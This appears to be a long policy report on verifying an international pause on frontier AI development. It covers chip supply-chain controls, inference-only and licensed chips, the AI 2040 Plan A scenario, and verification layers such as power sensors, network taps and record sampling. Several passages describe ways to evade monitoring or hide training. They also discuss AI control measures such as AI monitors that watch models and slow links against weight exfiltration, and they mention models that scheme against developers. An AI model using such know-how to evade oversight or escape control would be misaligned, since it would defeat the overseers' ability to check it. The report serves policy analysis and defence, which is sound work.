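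Later stages of production are also concentrated in a few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in most AI chips, and that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. It concludes that governments could halt production altogether if they had to. It also considers secret factories for frontier AI chips infeasible today because they would be too large and complex.

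These later stages may be the best place to look for cheating. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites an estimate that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production, which makes the processors. A cheater might therefore hide some AI processors among chips for phones and computers, but would find it harder to hide the packaging and memory. The HC1 needs neither, so if all approved chips were like it, an order for both would be suspicious. That test would be weaker if governments also approved decoding chips that use high-bandwidth memory.

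These controls apply only to new chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges that tracking production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. It also warns that a new manufacturing method that did not need huge factories could make production hard to track.

A hardwired pause would keep chip factories open, which makes it easier to reverse than closing them. A government that left the agreement could order training-capable chips from plants that had been making inference-only ones. It would need designs, production time and the right packaging, so its rivals would have more warning than if it already had the chips. But that warning might be only months or a couple of years, much less than it would take to rebuild the supply chain from nothing.

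### Whether the pause could last ten years

Eichengreen and his co-authors say that a pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They base this on the scale of frontier training. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The article says that a model significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. An evader would have to collect these chips and convince the world that the chips were being used for something else.

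The number needed falls as algorithms improve, and the authors acknowledge that this could make cheating easier to hide. In their public accounts, they give no rate of improvement for the ten-year figure. The erosion formula in the previous section gives the effect of different rates.

Suppose that training a dangerous model would take ten times as much compute as training Astra, or a million of the same chips running for about five months. Suppose also that the world has 20 million of these chips and that governments find 99.9% of them, leaving 20,000. In the worst case, one evader controls all 20,000.

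| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Chips needed after five years | Chips needed after ten years | Years until 20,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 130,000 | 17,000 | 9.6 |
| 2× | 31,000 | 980 | 5.6 |
| 3× | 4,100 | 17 | 3.6 |

On these assumptions, the pause lasts ten years only if efficiency improves by less than about 1.48× a year, far below the usual estimate of 3×. An evader who could run the chips for two years would need fewer of them, which would lower the limit to about 1.26× a year.

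The ten-year figure could still be right, because losing the chips for large experiments should itself slow algorithmic progress, perhaps by a lot. The hidden chips might also belong to hundreds of owners who never combine them. But Eichengreen and his co-authors concede that it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on a single computer, so some research would continue. A forecaster who accepts the ten-year figure is therefore also predicting that algorithmic progress would slow to well under half its historical rate.

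### Chips that need a licence

Another approach is to build chips that can still train models but stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their licence. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits. Each circuit would generate a random number and accept only a licence that includes that number and carries the authority's digital signature. Because the number changes, the owner could not reuse an old licence. When the licence ran out, the circuits would block the chip. Disabling a few of them would not help an attacker much, because the rest would still block it.

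Licensed chips are more flexible. The authority could end a pause by issuing licences, without waiting for factories to make new hardware. In an emergency, it could also stop inference by refusing to renew licences. A model-specific chip with no licence requirement would keep running as long as it had power.

But a licensed chip remains dangerous if its lock fails. A government with enough time and expertise might defeat the security circuits, and anyone who stole the signing key could license every chip that accepts it. An inference-only chip has no hidden ability to unlock. Krueger emphasises that nobody could use one to advance the AI frontier, even if they stole, seized or smuggled it.

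Governments would also struggle to agree on who should hold the key. If the United States held it, China would have to accept that a rival could shut down its AI industry. If each government held the key to its own chips, either could resume training whenever it liked. If the chips required both governments' signatures, either could stop the other's chips by withholding its own. A basic licence also controls only whether a chip runs, not what it computes, so inspectors would still need a way to tell training from inference.

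The two approaches overlap. Holliday suggests that inference-only chips could run only models that have passed safety standards. A model-specific chip does this by design, but a chip that accepts several models would need a way to identify approved ones, most likely a digital signature. Somebody would again have to guard the signing key, although a stolen key would do less damage than with licensed chips, since it would let people run unapproved models but not train new ones efficiently.

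### The years before the old chips are gone

Neither design would help much at the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years. Factories would then need time to make enough of them. Until they did, the pause would depend on checking what ordinary chips were doing.

Governments could adopt simple rules in the meantime. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for example, suggests requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Fithian admits that the tools for verifying such a rule are still in development and will probably take time to become reliable. He argues that they need to catch only enormous violations, since a company could hardly disguise a training run on 100,000 chips as ordinary business. This is convincing for the first year or two, but the violations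 that matter become smaller each year, as the table shows, so verification would have to improve while the old chips were still disappearing.

How quickly existing training-capable chips would disappear is uncertain. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that technical estimates put their useful life at one to three years, partly because heavy use damages them and partly because better chips replace them. If so, most of the old stock would be gone soon after production stopped. But if replacement chips that cannot train models took four years to arrive, the world would run short of computing capacity first, and companies would press governments to allow more training-capable chips. An evader could also keep chips in storage, where they would wear out much more slowly, so governments would probably have to collect and destroy old chips rather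 than wait for them to fail.

### Training that needs little compute

A hardwired pause is designed to prevent large training runs, but developers can also improve a finished model with much smaller ones. A modest stock of old chips might be enough to train an adapter or to teach an existing model to reason better about a particular subject.

Inference-only chips could even help an evader post-train a model in secret. In reinforcement learning, a common method of post-training, a model attempts many problems and developers adjust its weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so an evader could do it on approved chips, using an approved model, and adjust the weights on a few hidden training chips. Inspectors would see a lot of inference but might find nothing illegal.

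Holliday responds to the worry about self-improvement by arguing that neither a person nor an AI system could use inference-only chips to train a successor. This argument covers the approved chips alone, but not an evader who combines them with hidden chips. Approving only model-specific chips without adapter memory would limit the evader's use of the improved model, because it could not run on the approved chips. The evader could still run it on the hidden chips, but for fewer users.

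Cheaper chips would also make it cheaper to raise a model's capability by using more compute at inference. Ansari lists methods such as sampling many answers, combining several models, or giving a model tools and letting it work as an agent. Governments would need to test a model with heavy inference before approving it, because they could not withdraw a model-specific chip by changing its software.

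### Chinese chip production

China is the country most likely to be able to make advanced chips without outside help. Fithian says it has come closest to building a complete domestic supply chain but is still some way off. It can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still imports other components. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, a campaign group's page based on 2024 figures, describes the Chinese company SMIC's progress towards 7- and 5-nanometre chips without EUV machines. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* argues that TSMC's methods are hard to copy because no single employee knows them all.

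According to Fithian, China also has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. A secret Chinese project that could overtake the United States looks unlikely for now. The plan is less secure towards the end of a ten-year pause, because China has already done part of the work of replicating the supply chain.

The agreement would therefore have to cover Chinese factories too. Beijing may find this hard to accept, because it has spent years trying to escape dependence on foreign suppliers and would now have to open its plants to inspectors and stop making training-capable chips. China would also be behind when the pause began. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months, about twice its present size, if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones. But a pause would also stop the United States from extending its lead, and Beijing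 may value that more than the chance to catch up.

Fithian thinks that if China refused, supply chain controls could slow it considerably, but imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one. Holliday says the United States could pause alone for a while, which might interest China in joining. The ten-year plan requires both countries.

### The cost to industry

The paper predicts that the economy would keep most of the benefits of AI because companies could go on using existing models, perhaps more cheaply. This is an advantage over an agreement that shuts down AI chips altogether. The plan would also cost chip owners less than it might seem if they would have replaced most of their chips within three years anyway.

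Some businesses would still lose heavily. Makers of training-capable chips would have to redesign their main products, and frontier developers would lose the prospect of selling better models. Smaller companies that train their own specialised models would depend on whatever governments approved. Scientists also use training-capable chips for work unrelated to frontier AI, so Eichengreen and his co-authors propose internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use them for declared and transparent projects. The preserves would need close supervision because they would contain some of the last legal hardware that could train a new model.

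The largest drawback is the lost value of the better models that nobody would train. The authors answer that slowing AI is the purpose of the plan. They are more worried that companies whose models are already on the market would face no new competitors and could become privileged monopolists. The authors say governments would have to regulate these companies to prevent this.

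## AI 2040 Plan A: a slowdown, then a five-year pause

A hardwired pause would give up perhaps ten years of better models. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project, proposes letting AI improve before pausing development. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and AI developed under their joint supervision reaches the level of top human experts by 2035. Development then stops for five years while researchers work out how to make stronger systems safe, and resumes in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

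The AI Futures Project is an American non-profit best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of how a race between the two countries might end in superintelligence. The new scenario, called Plan A, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that five of the six authors give their own plan odds of 3% to 15%. The same authors give 25–50% to Plan D, a race at nearly full speed, and consider it the most likely path. The 2030 date is not firm either. It is the year by which the lead author, Thomas Larsen, saw roughly even odds of fully automated AI research when he started the project.

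### The deal of 2029

The American president proposes the deal and Beijing accepts. Chinese leaders share American worries about job losses and losing control of AI, and also fear what the United States might do to China if it reached superintelligence first. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some passages of the scenario, adds in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China is losing the race, so a tie that both sides enforce would suit it.

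The two governments do not trust each other, so they begin with crude checks that can start immediately. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers publicly declare their big chip purchases and sales. The declarations start with companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same computing power). Within a year, governments have accounted for the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Analysts from many countries study the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites.

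About 1% of compute sales still cannot be traced to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips. Satellite images later reveal data centres that hold half of this compute. Both governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward about the rest.

During this first year, all new training stops. Companies may keep running existing models, but each side fits the other's data centres with devices that confirm no training takes place. Inspectors could also re-run a sample of declared computations to check that the results match. Alexander estimates that better monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. Each country would then move its chips into licensed data centres that the other's auditors can inspect, and auditors in the chip plants would make sure new chips go there too. By the end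 of 2029, most of the world has joined.

### Open research and growing compute

Under Plan A, training resumes in 2030 and AI research continues in public, whereas MIRI would limit compute and ban much AI research. The world's stock of AI compute grows 300-fold, from about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 to 60 billion in 2034. Governments try to make this growth, rather than better algorithms, the main source of progress, because they can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm.

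In Plan A, companies have to publish almost all their AI research, including how they train each frontier model. The models' weights and what people do with the models stay private. Rival companies and outside auditors could then warn about dangerous methods, and it would be very hard to build a hidden loyalty into a model. Companies should also have less reason to look for better algorithms, since they would have to share any they found with competitors. Because the research is public, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the frontier.

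Publication probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress much. One reader told AI Futures Project that a company would still gain from being the first to use a new method. Another recalled a podcast on which Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, heard the argument that researchers like to publish, so openness might attract them to the field. Dean found this compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, not transparency.

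Some critics want the opposite policy. One participant in the same discussion argued that governments should punish researchers for sharing advances, because someone will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. One of the authors replied that such a rule would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another participant pointed out that under the critic's proposal to place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the algorithm and either could run it in secret. How much this matters depends on whether such an algorithm exists. Plan A largely assumes that it does not, and a third participant agreed, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, discussed earlier, supports that view, but other evidence is less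 clear.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

To deter both countries from breaking the deal, each builds its new data centres where the other could easily attack them, with China building in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them to keep the Americans from getting the chips. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. AI 2040 Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". A government that broke the deal would expect to lose nearly all its compute, and the attacks would mainly destroy hardware rather than kill people.

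The arrangement covers only new data centres, but leaving out the existing ones would matter less every year. By 2034, the chips that existed in early 2029 would make up at most one three-hundredth of the world's compute.

It is less clear whether governments would carry out the threat. Canada is a member of NATO, so a Chinese strike there could start a much larger war, but a government that hesitated might have its data centres seized intact. Electricity is also a problem. A reader objected that Mongolia has far too little, and AI Futures Project replied that AI on this scale would need new power stations anyway, so companies might as well build them in Mongolia.

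### Why development stops in 2035

For AI systems at the level of top human experts, the case for safety rests mainly on control, meaning measures that stop a system from causing harm even if its goals are bad. Alexander describes data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything a model does and report anything suspicious to human monitors. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so development has to stop before anyone builds one.

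The expert-level systems then spend the pause on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. Researchers need this help before they can fully trust the systems that give it, so they would begin with work that people can check, use it to build more trustworthy systems, and give those systems harder problems. By 2040 governments have handed so much over to AI that people could no longer shut it all down, and regulators slowly relax the limits.

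One reader doubted that control would work even on today's reasoning models. An author answered that if control fails on AI less capable than top experts, development should stop at whatever lower level is safe, and that if alignment takes longer than expected, the pause should last longer. The pause would therefore end when regulators judge that AI is safe, and 2040 is an example of when that might happen.

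Alexander argues against planning for a much longer pause because agreements between rivals seldom last for decades. Eventually, hidden chips would be enough for a breakout, and better chips and algorithms would let someone train a dangerous model on a few scattered computers. A long delay would also postpone help from AI against other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Gan, whose model of the shrinking response window appeared earlier, has tested whether a five-year pause of this kind could hold.

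AI 2040 Plan A also expects Americans to become much richer during the slow years. In the scenario, American output grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, and fees on compute and robots fund payments to every American adult of $45,000 that year and about $1 million in 2035. This would answer much of the complaint that a moratorium postpones the benefits of AI. But the paper describes these numbers, which come from its own economic model, as uncertain, and several readers doubted that robots could build factories and power stations so quickly. According to Hamamoto, people outside the United States would receive an average of only $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The paper calls this a concession to political reality, but it would also give other countries less reason to support the deal.

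### The covert project

The deal fails if one side can secretly reach superintelligence while the other complies. In one branch of the scenario, China tries this with a covert project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's compute at the start of 2029. A project this large would be difficult to hide. Using the earlier estimate that one H100 draws as much power as one American home, it would draw as much as half a million homes, although newer chips would need less.

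Alexander reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and he considers a country that hides the remaining 1.5% of its own. If the hidden chips came to 500,000 H100-equivalents, the country would own about 33 million in total, a sixth of the world's stock. Hamamoto points out that the figure is different in the main scenario, where each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute.

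The covert project makes very slow progress, reaching the level of top human experts only in about 2043 and superintelligence in 2044. A reader asked why it would take more than ten years to do what an open race would do in one. AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, so the covert project would have only 1/200 as much research compute.

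The more strongly research depends on compute, the more this slows the project. As a rough illustration, suppose the speed of progress is proportional to Cᵅ, where C is the compute available for research and α is between 0 and 1. A project with 1/200 of the compute would then need 200ᵅ years to make one year's progress.

| α | Years needed for one year's progress |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 14 |
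| 0.7 | 41 |
| 1 | 200 |

The model behind AI 2040 Plan A is more detailed, but the scenario's dates are roughly what this formula gives for α = 0.5. If compute mattered less (α = 0.3), a project that began in 2030 would reach superintelligence around 2035, just as everyone else stopped.

Published research would also help the covert project, which could copy every new algorithm. This is another reason Plan A calls for progress to come from larger data centres, which a covert project cannot copy. If regulators failed to slow algorithmic progress, the covert project would move faster than Plan A assumes.

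The project would also have to replace its chips. A reader suggested that most chips fail after about five years, and the Princeton estimates in the previous section are even shorter. Unless it had stored spares before the deal, a project that lasted fourteen years would need to get at least two new sets of chips while foreign auditors watched the factories.

An author thought governments would very likely detect a project of this size even with ordinary methods, but was less sure of this. By 2040 governments in the scenario are very confident that no covert project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and can verify computations without exposing secrets. *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that anyone who wanted to cheat would then need an excuse for refusing a test. One author thought such lie detectors about two-thirds likely if AI stopped at the level of top experts, and told a reader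 that none of this was "particularly load-bearing" for whether Plan A is a good idea. That is hard to reconcile with the governments' confidence in 2040, unless ordinary intelligence work would be enough.

Much of the protection comes from how long a covert project would take. If intelligence services had a constant 10% chance of finding the project each year, it would have a 23% chance of staying hidden for fourteen years. At 15% a year this falls to about 10%, and at 20% to about 4%. These rates are only examples, and holding them constant probably overstates the chance of detection, because a project that survives its first years is likely to be one of the better hidden ones.

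*Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty". It also says further work could improve the analysis considerably and might find new ways to prevent or detect such projects.

### Compute that builds up before a collapse

The compute accumulated during the slowdown could fuel a sudden race if the deal failed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, calls this compute "dry tinder". A government that kept control of 2% of the compute that exists in 2034 would have 1.2 billion H100-equivalents, six times as much as the whole world had when the deal began. It would also start with AI nearly at the level of top experts and far more robots to build whatever the AI designed.

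Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's authors see a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the deal would have roughly even odds of lasting intact from 2029 to 2040.

AI 2040 Plan A answers that each side would destroy the other's data centres if the deal failed, so most of the chips would be gone before anyone could use them. A critic of the plan described how a cheater might get round this by secretly building an AI smarter than anyone else's, using it to plan how to move a few percent of the declared chips out of the rival's reach, and connecting it to those chips and to existing robots. If the destruction worked as intended, 500,000 hidden chips might become one of the largest stocks left in the world.

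Open research would also make a renewed race harder to contain. One reader feared that the world would go from having one company that might create superintelligence to having dozens of laboratories that might. The authors want AI to spread widely because they think a few laboratories racing in secret would be worse, but after a collapse there would be many more developers to restrain.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a 95% chance of a great future if governments follow the plan well for ten years. The estimate is 50% for ten years of harsh compute caps with no exception for safety research, and 20% for no slowdown at all. The author concedes that even a well-managed slowdown might do harm if governments did not deal with the accumulated compute. The 95% estimate also applies only if the deal lasts, which the team considers about as likely as not.

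### Who would decide, and who would stay in

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* predicts that an attempt to follow Plan A would fail to achieve its authors' goals. One cause could be disputes between governments, which would have to agree how quickly to raise the limit on capability, whether a company's safety case is good enough and which new algorithms to forbid. Plan A is less clear than MIRI's draft about who would settle a disagreement. Alexander describes countries other than the United States and China as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In the scenario, the two presidents settle some limits by telephone. One reader thought this gave personal diplomacy too large a role, since governments normally negotiate such things through long procedures.

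A reader who despaired of regulating algorithms told AI Futures Project a story about how such regulation might fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and its lenient national regulator approves it. Academics suspect the model is smarter, but the standard tests do not show it. By the time the American regulator has talked to the Indian one, European and American companies have copied the method. Months later there are signs that the technique makes models more likely to scheme against their developers, but the president is dealing with a war and several other disputes about AI.

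The reader concluded that regulation probably could not slow algorithmic progress by more than half. If the compute needed for a given capability normally falls by a factor of three a year, progress at half that pace would still cut it by a factor of about 1.7 a year, or about 16 over the five-year pause. To keep capability from rising, governments would have to lower their limits on training compute by the same amount or test every new model very thoroughly.

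Better monitoring alone would not make states want to stay in the deal. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* considers Plan A the best published blueprint, but argues that its main weakness is conduct, not technology. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. Alexander admits that America makes only good choices in the story, although the authors tried to have every other country act in its own interest.

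Whether fear of AI would be enough to hold the deal together depends on whether the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, the two games described at the start of this report. One participant in the discussion argued that each power can always gain an advantage from AI somewhat more powerful than the agreed limit. If both feared AI more, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain by exceeding it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Another participant expected both governments to be so frightened of AI that neither would attempt a covert project, which is closer to the trust dilemma. One reply to the first argument was that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when they would gain by breaking them. That may be true, but it is a weak basis for a deal meant to work without trust.

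Leaders' interests may also differ from their countries'. A reader asked why Xi Jinping and his circle would accept a deal that made ordinary Chinese people much richer but reduced the leaders' own power. Someone replied that they would otherwise probably lose the race to the United States, which might remove or even kill them. But the same person thought that Beijing still regards AI as merely an important economic and military technology. If so, the argument will not persuade Chinese leaders until they change their minds about AI.

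### Plan S and limits on the supply of compute

"AI 2040 Plan A" compares its plan with other choices that the United States could make in 2029. The estimates below are by Eli Lifland, a co-author, as reported by Hamamoto. He measures the slowdown by the time between AI that fully automates coding and AI that could take over the world.

| Plan | Length of that period | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
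|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown by agreement | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | About 2–3 years | 50% | 25% |
| C+: domestic regulation and export controls | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C: leading company uses some of its lead for safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the plans below it in the table. His 42% for Plan A is much lower than the 95% above because he is estimating what happens if governments attempt the plan, and they might carry it out badly.

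He gives no such figures for Plan S, which would stop frontier progress for at least a few years and perhaps indefinitely. One of the authors told a reader that Plan S is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". Their main objection is that the shutdown would probably break down at some point and the race would resume, with little gained from the delay.

A reader proposed to prevent this by destroying many of the chips, the chip plants and the machines that make them, and by dispersing the engineers who know how to build them. The reader estimated that if the agreement then failed, it would take 10–20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train frontier models again, giving governments time to make a new agreement. An author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about covert projects. Under Plan A, a cheater with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little,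 because everyone else would have vastly more. In a world without AI chips, the same project could make its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient over a decade and then be only a few years from fully automating AI research.

The reader was less afraid of this and thought spies had a more than 70% chance of finding the project. Governments that had blown up their own factories would then very probably bomb it. Even if the project succeeded, a cheater without an existing stock of robots and chips would have to build factories that others could see. A breakout at that stage would be harder to hide than under Plan A, where much of the industry a cheater needs would already exist.

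Plan S, too, would have a problem with accumulated compute if governments let chip production grow during the shutdown. Another participant warned that several more decades of chip progress would make the eventual race much faster, possibly so fast that the shutdown did more harm than good. That participant would reduce the number of chips and chip plants and ban research into more efficient chips.

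Another variant, Plan A*, comes from a contributor at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips instead of building vast data centres. They would not stop development, and would accept that algorithms keep improving, though more slowly. The contributor thinks that in many possible futures this alone could gain 15–30 years. A participant in the discussion rated it among about five plans that can compete with the published Plan A.

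Compared with Plan A, this would leave much less compute for a sudden race and would demand less of the regulators who judge algorithms, but it would give up most of the promised growth. The figure of 15–30 years, like the ten years claimed for a hardwired pause, depends heavily on how much scarce compute slows research. Under the formula used for MIRI's cap, a limit that starts at 1/500 of the compute needed would hold for 15 years only if algorithmic efficiency improved by no more than about 1.5× a year, and for 30 years only if it improved by no more than about 1.2× a year. Both rates are far below the usual estimate of 3×.

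## How compliance could be checked

MIRI's cap, the hardwired pause and Plan A all depend on each government finding out what the other's chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most detailed designs for this, with six largely separate ways to check an agreement. It draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 specialists in fields such as computer security and AI hardware. RAND published it in July 2025 as a working paper, before formal peer review.

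The design covers work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. It could miss smaller projects, because monitoring them too would mean intruding on much more ordinary computing. The design would therefore not be enough to enforce MIRI's agreement, which covers clusters of more than 16 H100s.

### What inspectors have to establish

Inspectors would have to confirm that a country's declared computing follows the rules and that the country is not doing any undeclared large-scale computing.

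A declaration may be false, or it may accurately describe something the agreement forbids. Undeclared work may take place on chips that inspectors know about, or in a data centre they have never heard of.

A cheater can choose the easiest of these four routes. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation on three routes but only 30% on the fourth, a well-informed cheater would choose the fourth and face a 30% risk of being caught. Very precise checks on declared data centres would then add little until inspectors got better at finding hidden ones. Each of the six "layers" in the design is therefore meant to cover all four routes, so that the other layers still work if one fails.

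### The six layers

Security features built into the chips would give inspectors the most direct view of how the chips are used. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, which could keep a signed record of each job, including the code, the data and the resulting model. Chips could also require a licence to run, as in Petrie's off-switch design, which would make a hidden data centre useless.

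This layer is weak because inspectors would have to trust chips that their rival may have designed or made. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies in 2024. Owners often cannot repair such a flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) studies whether the counters already on a chip can distinguish training from inference. This approach would require no new hardware, but inspectors would still rely on what the chip reports about itself. Devices outside the chip could fill this gap because they would keep working even if the chip were compromised.

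Inspectors could use network taps, which copy data as it passes between chips or servers, and compare a random sample of this traffic with what the declared work should produce. Taps on the links between individual chips would show the most, but those links carry around a terabyte a second and use proprietary technology, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. Links between servers are easier to tap, though they carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Taps there would miss anything that stays inside a server, and no tap helps much if the operator encrypts the data and keeps the key. Baker and colleagues say that proving from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem.

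Power sensors would pick up some of what taps miss, since a calculation uses electricity even if its data never leaves the server. Training repeats the same cycle of calculation and communication many times, which leaves a rhythm in the power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to track this rhythm with a meter that takes only two readings a second. In simulated data centres, it caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight simulated ways of hiding a run worked. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of runs. Hiding small runs this way also took 93–267% more compute to get the same result.

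The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so inspectors watching a thousand data centres would get about one false alarm a day. It is also uncertain how well the method would work outside a simulation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) has begun to test a related approach on real hardware, with a current sensor on an Nvidia H200.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone do not show whether a chip is training an AI model or running, for example, a climate simulation. Inspectors would therefore also have to use network taps or re-run some of the declared work.

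The other three layers rely on people, because a project with many staff is hard to keep secret. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google 1,254 for Gemini. A whistleblower programme would protect and pay staff who report violations. As a precedent, the US financial regulator awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. To stop employers from identifying whistleblowers, the agreement could require all relevant staff to regularly visit an office that the inspectors control.

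Interviews may reveal a violation even if nobody wants to report it, because inspectors can compare employees' answers. But both interviews and whistleblower programmes could fail if the cheater used a small, loyal team of good liars. Better lie detectors might help, and AI 2040 expects governments to have them by the end of its pause. But Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

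Intelligence agencies are the last layer. They don't need permission from the government they are monitoring, and they may find a site whose staff the inspectors would never meet. But other countries cannot easily check an intelligence agency's claims, and good counter-intelligence may defeat the agency's efforts.

The technical layers would help most against a small, loyal team, because sensors work no matter how few people know about a project. This may become more important as AI systems take over engineering work and projects involve fewer people. Employees could also expose attempts to tamper with the technical layers. One interviewee who had worked in hardware manufacturing said that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several people's approval.

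If each of the six verification layers independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 98% chance. The real chance would be lower, because a government that controls the chip makers, the data centres and their staff might be able to undermine several layers at once.

### Checking one data centre

Suppose that a data centre with 100,000 H100s declares that it only runs an approved model for customers. An inspector has to confirm this.

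Inspectors would first count the chips and compare the serial numbers of a random sample with factory and shipping records. They would also compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, and install tamper-evident cameras.

The operator would then log each job, including the model used, the customer's input and the model's output. To keep these records secret, it would give inspectors only a hash of each one, a short string of characters calculated from the record's contents. If the operator later changed a record, the hash would no longer match, so inspectors could detect the change, provided the operator had handed over the hash before learning which records they would choose.

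Network monitoring would help show whether the log was complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world without a processor that both sides have to trust. This would reveal traffic missing from the log, but not whether the declared work was allowed.

Governments could also limit how fast data moves between racks of chips, which would normally hinder training much more than inference. But researchers are developing training methods that communicate less, so nobody knows how much the limit would slow a frontier training run. Periodically wiping the chips' memory might make the limit more effective, because a secret run would lose its progress. In an early test by the company Amodo Design, a wipe that inspectors could verify reportedly took about a day for one rack.

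Next, inspectors would choose records at random and run them again on computers they trusted. The approved model should give the recorded output when it receives the recorded input. Results can differ slightly because chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Software can prevent this, and the company Thinking Machines reports that doing so reduces speed by about 5%. An operator might also try to fabricate records that pass the test, so Baker and colleagues recommend further checks on the data and code. They note that researchers have tested these checks only in limited experiments.

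### How many records to check

Suppose that a fraction f of the records describe illicit work, and that inspectors check n of them at random. The chance that one check finds nothing illicit is 1 − f, so the chance that all n find nothing is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one illicit record is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are illicit, 100 checks have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

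| Illicit share of records (f) | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These numbers barely depend on the size of the data centre. If each server had eight chips and logged its work in ten-second pieces, this data centre would produce 108 million records a day. Re-running 299 of them would take less than 0.0003% of its computing power, so a small cluster of trusted computers would be enough.

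Inspectors would also have to work quickly. One per cent of this data centre is 1,000 chips, which could reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. To have a 95% chance of noticing before then, they would have to check about 25 records a day.

The calculation assumes that each record represents the same amount of work and has the same chance of selection. It also assumes that a check always detects illicit work and that honest records always pass. If checks detected illicit work only half the time, inspectors would need 598 checks instead of 299. If one in a thousand honest records failed by accident, 299 checks on an honest operator would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

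Most importantly, the illicit work has to be in the log. If the operator never recorded it, no amount of sampling would find it.

### Accounting for the computing power

Inspectors would look for unrecorded work by comparing what the chips could have done with what the log says they did. This is called compute accounting. Over thirty days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. The log accounts for this many of them:

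chip-hours explained = operations in the log / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

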